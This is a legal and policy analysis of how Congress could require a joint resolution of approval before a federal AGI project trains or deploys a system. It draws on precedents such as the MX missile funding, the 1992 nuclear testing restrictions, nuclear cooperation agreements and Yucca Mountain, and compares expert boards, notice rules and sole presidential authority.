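# How Congress Could Require Its Own Approval Before a Government AGI Project Trains or Deploys a System

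## What the approval requirement is and where it would apply

An approval requirement is a standing statutory ban on something the executive branch could otherwise do on its own authority. The ban lifts only when Congress enacts another law permitting one named action. Here, it would bind a government AGI (artificial general intelligence) project, meaning a programme that the federal government owns or directs and that trains or operates AI systems meant to match or exceed people at most cognitive work. The project would need permission for a covered run, which is a training run that crosses a threshold in the statute, and for a covered deployment, which is a use of the trained system, including use inside the government, that the statute makes subject to approval.

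To request approval, which the president must do, the White House sends Congress a submission, a package of public and classified documents that describes the planned training run or use. A member of Congress introduces a joint resolution of approval, and the House and Senate vote on the same text. If both pass it and the president signs it, the project may do only what the resolution names. If either chamber votes no, or never votes, the ban stays in force.

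No known US statute requires Congress to approve an AI system before the government trains or deploys it. The closest published proposal, by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe in May 2026, would require approval for high-risk government deployments. Nuclear weapons raise a similar worry because one person can order a launch. As War on the Rocks noted in an essay comparing the two technologies, members of Congress have introduced bills to limit the president's sole authority over the first use of nuclear weapons. An approval requirement would give a second decision-maker a say over a powerful AI system, but it would also cause some delay.

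### Why permission has to be a law

Under Article I of the Constitution, Congress can make law only by passing identical text in the House and Senate and then sending it to the president, a step lawyers call presentment. The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the measure or veto it by returning it to Congress. Two-thirds of each chamber can override a veto. Bills and joint resolutions both follow this process and have the same legal force, except that a joint resolution proposing a constitutional amendment does not go to the president. Concurrent resolutions, which both chambers pass, and simple resolutions, which only one passes, do not go to the president and do not make law.

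Starting in 1932, Congress wrote legislative vetoes into many statutes. These clauses let one chamber, both chambers or a committee block an executive decision without passing a law. The Supreme Court held them unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had overstayed a student visa, an immigration judge had suspended his deportation, and the House, acting alone under a clause in the immigration statute, cancelled the suspension. The Court reasoned that the House's vote was a legislative act because it changed the legal rights of a person outside Congress, and that a legislative act must pass both chambers and be presented to the President. An approval requirement does not have this defect, because both the ban and the joint resolution that lifts it are laws.

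### Blocking by not acting

Under an approval requirement, the project needs approval from both chambers, so either one can stop it alone by withholding approval. The House, for example, can vote the resolution down or leave it in committee. That is lawful under *Chadha* because the run was already illegal, so the House's failure to approve it changes nobody's rights. People may still call this arrangement a congressional veto, but the term is imprecise because a veto is an act that stops something, and here Congress can stop the project by doing nothing.

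Under an approval requirement, either 218 representatives or 51 senators could stop the project by voting no, assuming all members vote. Under the Senate's ordinary rules, 41 senators could also stop it by refusing to end debate. If the statute instead let the president proceed unless Congress enacted a joint resolution of disapproval, the president would presumably veto that resolution. Congress would then need two-thirds of both chambers to stop the project, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators.

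A chamber that doesn't vote blocks the run, whether it studied the plan and found it dangerous, was too busy, or has leaders who dislike hard votes. Drafters can address this with an expedited procedure, a set of rules in the statute that forces a vote.

### What the government is doing now

No government AGI project of this kind is publicly known, but there have been calls for one. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created to advise it, urged lawmakers to set up and fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project that would race to acquire AGI. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort to build the atomic bomb (The Washington Times, 2024). According to MeriTalk, the proposal was the first of the Commission's 32 recommendations, and the Commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

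The Commission addressed its advice to Congress, which matters because a Congress that founds a project by statute can write the ban into the same statute, when the president most wants the money and the authority. President Trump created the largest federal AI effort so far, the Genesis Mission, by executive order on 24 November 2025. The mission is an Energy Department programme to speed up science with AI. The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), compares the effort to the Manhattan Project. It directs the Energy Secretary to train scientific foundation models (large models that users adapt to many tasks) and to provide computing that can support large-scale training. The Secretary must report to the president once a year, but the order contains no step at which Congress approves a model or a use.

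Congress controls much of the money. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Department of Energy's AI and quantum office, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*. A Senate draft of November 2026 would cap Genesis-related work across three offices at about $467.8 million. Around 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and companies have pledged another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports 297 projects in the first year. Congress can therefore already make the mission larger or smaller, but it has no regular occasion to vote on a particular system.

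Companies do most of the heavy training. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Models Team*, an April 2026 fact sheet, describes AI agents that run on top of US companies' best reasoning models, alongside versions tuned for the department and specialised models for fields such as chemistry. In May, Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that the start-up Reflection AI would supply models to the national laboratories. The closest thing to a government-sponsored model is Genesis-Science-1, which the Department of Energy (2026) announced in August as the first of a family of science models with openly released weights. In *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026), the company Arcee AI commits to securing the computing power, curating the data and training the model, while government scientists supply material, define tasks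 and check results. A science model is a long way from AGI, but a company could train an AGI system for the government under a similar arrangement, and a statute that covered only runs on government machines would not apply.

The government is moving faster on deployment. In June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI by the military and intelligence agencies through closer partnerships with AI companies, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum, published by the White House as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also orders an update of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. Agencies must also draw up a roadmap for wider access to computing, including high-security AI facilities, according to MyChesCo's *Trump Orders Faster AI Deployment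 Across U.S. Military, Intelligence Agencies*. Those facilities could in principle serve a government project later, but for now the memorandum mainly concerns models that agencies buy.

The meaning of federal ownership is less settled. On 5 June, Trump said the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Lichtenberg 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). A minority shareholding would not by itself let federal officials direct a training run, but it would make the phrase "owned by the federal government" much harder to apply. A drafter would have to choose a test, such as a percentage of shares or a right to give instructions.

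The newest body is the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force that Trump announced on 4 October 2026 under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI.) It coordinates federal policy and answers to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reported that it will not be a research laboratory. According to The Business Times' *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight*, it must report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibility for the technology, which means by 1 February 2027 if counted from the announcement.

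Early signs do not point to a government project. Officials expect the Force to leave industry mainly responsible for managing risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, although the White House may extend the Force's work or move it to an agency. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". The same argument would support a government project if the companies fell behind, and opponents of an approval requirement would use it against any rule that adds weeks to a schedule.

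### The votes in the next Congress

The 120th Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 with Democrats controlling both chambers and Trump in the White House. Democrats have won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026), with one race in Minnesota and two in Louisiana still open. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gave the same House figures on 1 December and reported a 56 to 44 Democratic majority in the Senate. The 56 include two independents who sit with the Democrats.

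| Step | House votes | Republicans needed | Senate votes | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the statute | 218 | 0 | 51 | 0 |
| End debate | no such hurdle | 0 | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto | 290 | 28 to 31 | 67 | 11 |

The table assumes that every member votes and that no Democrat defects. The range in the House depends on who wins the three open seats. An override would be harder in the Senate, where supporters would have to win over a quarter of the Republicans, compared with fewer than a fifth in the House.

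A veto is likely, since the statute would constrain the president who has to sign it. Before the election, Trump also said he would "veto everything" from a Democratic Congress, according to The Rio Times' *US Democrats Prepare to Take Both Chambers* (2026), though he has since softened on healthcare. Some Republicans do want AI legislation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's model in an emergency. The law firm also reports that the Senate voted 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance a permitting bill with provisions on data centres' electricity costs. That margin would be enough to override a veto, but action on electricity costs is popular, so the vote is weak evidence that eleven Republican senators would restrain a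 project run by their own president. None of the frontier-AI bills the firm describes would have Congress vote on a particular system.

Supporters could instead attach the requirement to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence authorisation or a spending bill. Lau and colleagues described lawmakers doing this in November 2026 with export controls on AI chips. The president could still veto the bill, but would lose everything else in it. Otherwise supporters would probably have to wait for a president who wants the requirement, which means January 2029 at the earliest under the normal election calendar.

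Once the statute exists, it is easier to keep than to repeal, because a president who opposes it needs a new law and either chamber can refuse to pass one. But no Congress can bind a later one, and a single sentence in a future spending bill could lift the ban if members missed it or chose to let it through.

### An Energy Department project as an example

Suppose the Energy Department sets up a project of its own, with federal officials directing the training, and plans a run of 5×10²⁷ arithmetic operations. The largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025 was about 5×10²⁶, for xAI's Grok 4, so the planned run is ten times that size. Companies may well have closed some of the gap since. A chip of the kind common in data centres in 2024 performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If the department had a million of them and kept them 40 per cent busy, the run would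 take

5×10²⁷ ÷ (10⁶ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 1.25×10⁷ seconds,

or about 145 days. A 30-day wait for a vote would add about a fifth to that, unless the department sent its submission while it was still installing the chips.

If the statute's threshold is below 5×10²⁷, this run is covered, and the department may not begin it until Congress approves a submission from the president. In the House of 2027, the Democrats could approve the run without any Republican votes, or reject it even with 41 of their own members absent. Suppose both chambers approve, the president signs the resolution, and the department trains the model. If the intelligence agencies then ask to use it to analyse intercepted communications, the president must send a second submission, because the resolution permitted only the training run. The House may reject that use even though it approved the training. The department would then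 have a finished model that the agencies could not lawfully use for that work, unless the president claimed a constitutional power to proceed without approval.

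## Past laws that made government programmes wait for Congress

Congress has made a few federal programmes wait for its approval, nearly all of them nuclear. The MX missile is the closest match to a government AGI project. The government was building the missile for its own use, the president strongly supported it, and both chambers had to vote before the government could spend most of the money.

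### The MX missile, 1985

The MX was a land-based missile that carried ten nuclear warheads. Ronald Reagan, who called it the Peacekeeper, wanted to put 100 of them in existing silos near Cheyenne, Wyoming. Critics thought a Soviet first strike would destroy missiles in fixed silos, and Congress released the money in instalments. In May 1983 it released $625 million, by 239 votes to 186 in the House and 59 to 39 in the Senate, according to a news report in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive. It did so by concurrent resolution. The Supreme Court decided *Chadha* a month later, and when Congress next held back MX money, it required joint resolutions to release it.

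In 1984, Congress made $1.5 billion of funding for the MX missile depend on its later approval. This was a compromise after a fight so close that Vice President George Bush had to break a tie in the Senate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$1.5 Billion Asked for 21 MX Missiles*. Section 110 of *Public Law 98-525* (1984), that year's defence authorisation act, allowed $2.5 billion for the MX. The Air Force could commit $1 billion straight away to deploy the first 21 missiles, buy parts in advance and stock spares. It could not commit the other $1.5 billion, which was for up to 21 more missiles, until President Reagan had sent Congress a report and Congress had then enacted two successive joint resolutions approving the spending.

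Congress required two resolutions because it handles money in two stages. One law authorises a programme, another appropriates funds for it, and different committees write each. The MX therefore needed four favourable votes, two in each chamber. The act fixed the wording of the authorising resolution and barred amendments to it. It also removed the resolution from any committee that had held it for 15 days and capped debate at ten hours.

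The act did not let Reagan report before Saturday, 2 March 1985, and he sent his report on Monday, 4 March. In his covering letter, *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on the MX Missile* (1985), he argued that delay would signal to the Soviet Union that the United States lacked resolve. He also tied the missile to the arms-control talks then opening in Geneva, where he wanted it as a bargaining chip.

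The Senate approved the first resolution on 19 March by 55 votes to 45, with ten Democrats voting for it and eight Republicans against, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Frees MX Funds, 55 to 45*. It passed the second the next day by the same margin. On 26 March the House approved the authorising resolution by 219 to 213, with 61 Democrats joining 158 Republicans, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Votes MX Funding, 219-213*. If three of those 219 members had switched sides, the resolution would have failed on a tie. The House gave final approval on 28 March by 217 to 210, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Gives Final Approval for 21 More MXs, 217 to 210* (1985). Reagan signed both resolutions on 4 April, as Associated Press' *President Signs MX Funding Resolutions* recorded, 31 days after he had sent his report.

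Factors besides the missile's merits helped decide the House vote. Speaker Tip O'Neill, a Democrat, said that on the afternoon before the vote he had thought the opponents were winning. The White House had brought its chief negotiator back from Geneva to lobby members, and he telephoned at least one of them. O'Neill also pointed to $99 billion in federal spending that the administration could steer towards particular districts. Another Democratic leader, Bill Alexander, said some members believed that Republicans would spend less money trying to unseat them if they voted yes. A president who wanted Congress to approve a training run could put the same kinds of pressure on members.

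The House Armed Services Committee had sent the MX measure to the floor by 37 votes to 8, according to the Los Angeles Times' *MX Wins Again in Senate; Fight Shifts to House* (1985). Reagan would have won easily if the 1984 act had left the decision to that committee, but the full House nearly stopped him.

Congress was voting late in the programme. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, estimated that the government had already spent $12.5 billion of the $26.3 billion needed for the full 100 missiles. Members who voted no would have had to defend abandoning a weapon that was almost half paid for. Members would face the same pressure in a vote on a training run if the government had already built the data centre.

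Reagan had planned to ask for 48 more missiles in the next budget, but by September Congress was proposing to stop at 50 in total. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, replied that the Pentagon had "no problem" with the cut, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). Congress made the cut through the ordinary budget, without a special approval procedure.

The 1984 act put a weaker restriction on another weapon, an anti-satellite missile that the Air Force launched from an F-15 fighter. The act barred testing the missile against an object in space until Reagan had certified four things to Congress. One was that the United States was trying in good faith to negotiate limits on such weapons with the Soviet Union. The bar lifted 15 days after Congress received the certification, without any vote. The act separately limited the Air Force to two successful tests that fiscal year.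 In September 1985 a pilot destroyed an old American satellite with the missile. Congress had been given notice and about two weeks to pass a new law blocking the tests, and Reagan could have vetoed that law.

### Nuclear tests, 1992

In 1992 Congress restricted nuclear testing by banning the tests themselves as well as spending on them. The restrictions, which Senators Mark Hatfield, James Exon and George Mitchell attached to the annual energy and water spending bill, became section 507 of Public Law 102-377. The section began with a nine-month moratorium, which ran until 1 July 1993.

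From then until the end of September 1996, the government could carry out up to five tests a year and fifteen in all, mostly of warheads with new safety features. Before each year's tests, the president had to send Congress a report and wait 90 days. Congress could block the tests in that time only by passing a joint resolution of disapproval. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the section banned underground tests after 30 September 1996 unless another country tested. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space.

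President George H. W. Bush signed the bill on 2 October 1992 but called section 507 "highly objectionable". He said the country still needed a small number of tests to keep its weapons safe and reliable, and he objected that the section would make American testing depend on what another country did. He promised to seek a new law that allowed the tests, and he did not claim a constitutional right to hold them anyway. He probably signed the bill partly because it also paid for the Superconducting Super Collider, a particle accelerator under construction in Texas that he supported.

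Bush obeyed the moratorium, and engineers in Nevada stopped preparing a test called Icecap that had been planned for the spring of 1993. Bill Clinton extended the moratorium that July, so no test went through the reporting procedure. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since September 1992. Ernest Moniz, a former energy secretary, credits the law with prompting other countries to stop testing and calls it the foundation for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which Clinton signed in 1996 (*Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, 2022).

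The practice of not testing has long outlasted the legal ban. Under the original section, as reproduced in Justia's *2018 US Code* (2018), if a foreign state tests after the cut-off date, "the prohibition on United States nuclear testing is lifted". India and Pakistan both tested in May 1998. On a plain reading, this ended the ban for every kind of American test, less than two years after it began. Since 1998 presidents have refrained from testing as a matter of policy.

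An AI statute could fail in the same way if it let the government skip approval once a rival country had trained a comparable system. A single foreign training run would permanently end the ban, and the evidence for it might be much weaker than the evidence for a nuclear explosion. The drafter could avoid this by still requiring approval after a foreign run and treating the run only as a reason to ask Congress for it. A bill on nuclear testing now takes that approach.

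### The No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act

In autumn 2025 Donald Trump said he could restart nuclear testing. Lawmakers from states downwind of earlier tests wanted to make sure he could not do so without Congress, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). On 5 November Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democratic senator from Nevada, and four colleagues introduced the *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act* (2025).

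The bill would impose a true approval requirement. The government could hold an explosive test only if it met these conditions:

- Another country has tested since the bill became law, or there is a technical need. A technical need exists only if the heads of the weapons laboratories and the commander of the nuclear forces all conclude that a test is necessary to resolve a problem with a type of weapon.
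- The president has notified Congress at least 180 days before the proposed date, with reasons, costs and a timetable. The notice must be unclassified but may have a classified annex.
- Congress has enacted a joint resolution approving that testing.

The resolution would need the votes of two-thirds of all senators, or 67. That would let 34 senators block a test, the same number that can block a treaty when everyone votes. For a test with a technical need, the bill would give each chamber's armed services committee 60 days and then send the resolution to the floor, where debate could last up to ten hours in the Senate and 24 in the House. These time limits would not apply to a test in reply to a foreign one, so a committee chair could delay the resolution by not acting on it, even if the president wanted to respond quickly.

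Congress could get around the two-thirds rule. Under the bill's own terms, either chamber may change the fast-track rules at any time, and a later Congress could allow a test by ordinary law. Supporters of an AI statute could copy the 67-vote threshold to signal how serious a decision is, but they could not rely on it to stop a determined majority.

As of May 2026, congress.wiki's tracking page, *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act*, showed no action on the bill after its introduction, and the site's page for Steven Horsford's House version showed none either. In June 2026 the House Rules Committee (2026) posted the same approval text as a proposed amendment to another bill. An earlier version from the Congress of 2019 to 2021 (LegiList, *No Nuclear Testing Without Approval Act*) did not become law either. Any version that has not passed when the new Congress convenes will lapse, and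 its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Nuclear cooperation agreements

Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act governs the agreements that let American companies supply reactors and nuclear fuel to another country. These agreements cover exports, and reactors take years to build, so the law is a looser match for an AGI project. It is still useful because it contains both an approval rule and a disapproval rule.

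A nuclear cooperation agreement that meets all of the Atomic Energy Act's safeguards against the spread of nuclear weapons takes effect after 90 days of continuous session, not counting longer recesses, unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. If the president exempts an agreement from one of those safeguards, it cannot take effect until Congress enacts a joint resolution of approval. Congress adopted these rules in 1985 to replace a legislative veto that was unconstitutional under *Chadha*.

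The nuclear cooperation agreement with India needed Congress's approval because India had nuclear weapons and did not meet the Atomic Energy Act's requirement to open all its nuclear sites to international inspectors. In December 2006 Congress passed the Hyde Act, which let the president waive the inspection requirement but still required Congress to approve the final text. George W. Bush submitted the agreement on 10 September 2008. The usual review period would have run past the end of the session, as members were about to leave for the election, so Congress passed a separate bill that approved the agreement and waived the waiting period. The House passed the bill 298 to 117 on 27 September, and the Senate passed it 86 to 13 on 1 October. Bush signed it on 8 October.

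The 2026 civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia falls under the disapproval rule. Trump sent it to Congress on 24 August, according to the Associated Press's *Trump has submitted civil nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia to Congress* (2026). The Arab Gulf States Institute's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) gives the date as 24 July, but Reuters also places the submission in August. Democratic senators Jeff Merkley and Edward Markey introduced a resolution of disapproval on 15 October, according to the Office of Senator Jeff Merkley's *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026).

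In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution to block the Saudi civilian nuclear agreement. Aides from both parties expected a close result and doubted that opponents could override a veto, according to WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*. Unless the resolution succeeded, the agreement was due to take effect after 14 December. Even then it might be delayed. Merkley said the two governments had not exchanged all the documents it requires, and Trump insisted that Saudi Arabia first normalise relations with Israel.

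The time allowed for blocking the Saudi nuclear agreement was due to run out about three weeks before Democrats take over Congress. Reuters, in The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, reported that the resolution to block it was unlikely to win majorities in both chambers, and that its sponsors wanted members on the record anyway. Markey has also introduced the *No Nuclear Weapons for Saudi Arabia Act of 2026*, which would require a joint resolution of approval for this agreement. Under that rule, a close Senate vote would put the deal in danger, and if Trump failed to win approval from both chambers by January, he would have to ask a Democratic Congress.

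Approval was also quicker in these two cases. Congress approved India's agreement in 28 days, while the Saudi agreement had to wait 112 days for the review period to end without Congress acting. A willing majority can vote as soon as it is ready, but under a disapproval rule the president has to wait out the whole review period. An approval requirement is slower only when Congress is reluctant or distracted, though its opponents tend to assume it always is.

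### Yucca Mountain, 2002

Yucca Mountain is a ridge in Nevada where the Energy Department planned to bury the country's spent nuclear fuel. Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982, the president could recommend a site and the state's governor could object. An objection blocked the site unless Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it within 90 days of continuous session.

George W. Bush recommended Yucca Mountain on 15 February 2002, and Governor Kenny Guinn objected on 8 April. The House passed a resolution approving the site on 8 May by 306 to 117. Senate majority leader Tom Daschle opposed it. By custom, only the majority leader decides which measures the Senate takes up, but the 1982 act let any senator call for a vote on taking up this one. Supporters did so on 9 July and won by 60 to 39, and the Senate then passed the resolution by voice vote. Bush signed it on 23 July, 106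 days after the governor's objection and 158 days after his recommendation.

The government never used the site. The Energy Department applied for a licence in 2008, the Obama administration tried to withdraw the application in 2010, and Congress then stopped paying for the work. Congress's approval had allowed the project to proceed to licensing, but it did not oblige a later president or Congress to finish it. A joint resolution approving an AI training run would likewise permit the run without obliging the government to complete it.

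### How long each case took

| Case | What Congress had to do | Clock started | Clock stopped | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MX missiles | Enact two approvals | 4 March 1985 | 4 April 1985 | 31 |
| Anti-satellite test | Nothing | President's certification | Fixed by statute | 15 |
| Nuclear tests, 1993 to 1996 | Nothing | President's yearly report | Fixed by statute, never used | 90 |
| Yucca Mountain | Enact one approval | 8 April 2002 | 23 July 2002 | 106 |
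| US-India agreement | Enact one approval | 10 September 2008 | 8 October 2008 | 28 |
| US-Saudi agreement | Nothing | 24 August 2026 | 14 December 2026 (due) | 112 |
| Nuclear-testing bill | Enact one approval | President's notice | Not enacted | At least 180 |

The three completed approvals took between four weeks and three and a half months, including the wait for the president's signature. Congress took 21 days for India, 24 for the MX and 92 for Yucca Mountain.

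These figures make Congress look faster than it would be with a first submission from an AGI project, because members already knew the subjects well. They had argued about the MX for years and had voted on it in 1983 and 1984. They had settled the terms for India two years before they saw the final agreement. In 1987 they had told the Energy Department to study Yucca Mountain and no other site. Members would never have voted on anything like the first AGI submission, and many would need time to learn what a training run is. Later submissions would probably go faster.

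Congress also gave its approval all three times. This may mean an approval requirement rarely stops a president. It may also mean presidents drop or shrink projects they expect Congress to reject, and a list of votes would not include those cases. Three cases are too few to tell, though the 219 to 213 vote on the MX shows that Congress could have refused.

### How well the precedents fit

The MX, the anti-satellite missile and the nuclear tests are the nearest precedents, because in each case Congress restrained the government's work on its own weapons. Yucca Mountain was also a federal project, but its engineers were planning for thousands of years, so a delay of several months hardly mattered. The agreements with India and Saudi Arabia let private companies sell reactors abroad. They are good evidence about procedure but poor evidence of how a president would behave if Congress held up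 something he considered essential to national security.

A nuclear test is the weapons case most like a training run. Both are single events with a start date and long preparations, so a statute can name the event and ban it. But a training run would be easier to hide from Congress, because it looks much like the other work of a large data centre, while other countries can detect a nuclear test with seismometers. Developers also cannot fully predict a model's abilities before they train it, whereas Congress knew roughly what an MX missile would do before paying for one.

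The MX condition worked by restricting spending, because the Air Force could not get missiles without paying for them. But an AI company might train a model for the government on computing power it had secured itself, as Arcee AI agreed to do for Genesis-Science-1. A condition on federal spending might not cover that training, which is a reason to ban unapproved training directly as well, as Congress did with nuclear tests in 1992.

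No president defied any of these conditions. Reagan waited for his missile money, and George W. Bush waited for both India and Yucca Mountain, but each could expect Congress to approve. The best evidence that presidents comply comes from George H. W. Bush. He had said publicly that the country needed nuclear tests, but he held none in the 110 days he had left in office after signing the testing moratorium. He gave up little by waiting, however. The Soviet Union had collapsed, the moratorium was due to end in nine months, and he lost the election a month after signing it. None of these laws limited a president's command of forces in war, as the bills on nuclear first use would. Congress also never used them to refuse a president a weapon he believed he needed at once, and a refusal like that is the one most likely to lead to defiance over an AGI project.

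## Who should give approval: Congress, a committee, an expert board or the president alone

The full House and Senate voted on the MX missile, Yucca Mountain and the agreement with India. A statute could instead let a board of experts or a small committee of congressional leaders decide on a training run or deployment, or it could only require the president to tell Congress his plans. Any of these would probably be faster than two floor votes. Without such a statute, the president decides alone.

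| Who decides | Whose consent the president needs | How a president could get past a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| President alone | Nobody's | Nobody can refuse |
| President, with notice to Congress | Nobody's | Veto any law that blocks the plan |
| Expert board | Most of its members | Dismiss members and find replacements |
| Leadership committee | Most of its members | Argue that the committee's power is unconstitutional |
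| Congress, by enacted law | Both chambers | Change enough votes, or wait for an election |

### The president alone

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a case for government control of AGI in *The Project*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He argued that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, would at first be the most powerful military weapon and so needed a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons. He also argued that companies could not protect it from Chinese spies and that their chief executives should not hold that much power.

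He also expected events to move too fast for ordinary regulation. In one of his examples, safety tests on the next system give ambiguous results, and the project's leaders consider delaying a training run by three months. Then they receive intelligence that China has stolen the current model and is racing ahead. Congress could not vote on a series of decisions like that while the facts changed every week.

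Alexander Hamilton made an older argument for a single decision-maker. He thought one president could act faster and more secretly than a council, and that voters would know whom to blame. The Supreme Court repeated both points in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026).

Aschenbrenner directs most of his argument against the companies and does not want to leave Congress out. He expects it to take part because the project would cost trillions of dollars and need checks and balances, and he suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials. His argument about speed is also weaker for starting a training run than for making decisions in a crisis. The project's staff would know the start date of a large run well in advance, because engineers need time to install the chips. The three-month delay in his example is longer than Congress took to approve the MX money or the agreement with India.

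Aschenbrenner trusts the government's chain of command partly because generals can refuse illegal orders. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, warns that AI could remove this check. Soldiers and civil servants have their own values, a duty to obey the law and a fear of prosecution, so a president who wants to abuse his power has to worry that some will resist. Developers could build an AI system that obeys every order, and a single system might eventually do the work of whole bureaucracies. A president could then carry out an illegal plan with very few people able to refuse. Voters could still punish him at the next election, but that would be too late to prevent irreversible harm.

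### Telling Congress without asking it

The mildest restriction would require the president to tell Congress about a system but not to get its consent. Ashley Deeks, a law professor who has advised the National Security Council, would model it on the covert-action statute. That statute requires the president to sign a finding before a secret operation abroad, stating that the operation is necessary. The president must also share the finding with congressional leaders and the intelligence committees, generally before the operation starts.

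*Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (Deeks 2023) proposes that the president sign an "AI Determination" before an agency uses a high-risk tool. The determination would describe the tool, name the agencies that may use it, and state that its use is lawful, necessary for national security and worth the risk. The president would notify certain committees soon after signing and keep them informed about serious failures and changes. The rule would cover tools that could start a war or use force on their own, tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people, and tools that could cause a dangerous international dispute if other countries discovered them.

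Requiring the president's signature would make him personally answerable, and officials and lawyers from several agencies would probably examine a tool before he signed. Congress might also find this requirement easier to pass. Deeks argued in March 2026 that people generally agree more readily on procedures than on substantive rules, according to Carnegie Mellon University.

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced a notice bill that June, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. It would require a senior Pentagon official to confirm in writing that testing and legal review were complete before the military used AI for purposes such as lethal targeting. The defence secretary would have to notify both armed services committees 15 days before the first use of each category of application, or within 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. Because each notice would cover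 a category, the Pentagon might not have to notify the committees again when it replaced a system with a far more capable one. The notice rule would apply only to operational use, not to training runs.

Under either proposal, members who object can hold hearings or threaten to cut next year's budget, but to stop the president they would have to pass a law over his veto. Congress was in the same position in 1985, when it had 15 days' notice before the anti-satellite tests could begin. Notice restrains a president who cares what the committees think, and it gives Congress information it could use to write a stronger law later.

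### A board of experts

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a civilian board of technical experts. Congress would create the board by statute and give it power to decide whether the project may train a large model at a new threshold of computing power or use a model internally for specified kinds of research. The project's technical teams would have to give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated purpose. Consequential decisions would need a supermajority.

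An expert board could judge a safety case better than most members of Congress. Its members would have the same access to data centres, staff and information as on-site contractors, so they could follow a system for months instead of reading one submission. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategy to others, though she concedes that the two overlap. A board member who fears that China is ahead may unintentionally accept a riskier training run.

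Hastings-Woodhouse's main model is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at the Energy Department's nuclear weapons sites. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, no more than three may belong to one party, and all must be respected experts in nuclear safety. But the Energy Department can reject that board's recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse wants binding decisions, which makes the board she proposes closer to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the agency that licenses nuclear power plants.

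Finding members for an expert board would be harder in AI than in nuclear safety, because AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and even about who counts as an expert. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk. A president could appoint qualified people who are more optimistic about the risk, and so determine many of the board's decisions in advance.

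The president could also dismiss members who voted against him. Congress had long tried to prevent this at agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law. The 1914 act that created the FTC allowed a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and the Supreme Court upheld that rule in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service did not fit his priorities, and Slaughter sued.

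On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be free to dismiss the officers who use it on his behalf. The FTC uses executive power when it makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them.

An AGI board would probably have the same constitutional problem as the FTC, even though the Court did not define executive power completely and the board would regulate a government project instead of private companies. A board that could stop the Energy Department from training a model would interfere with the president's control of his own departments even more directly than the FTC did.

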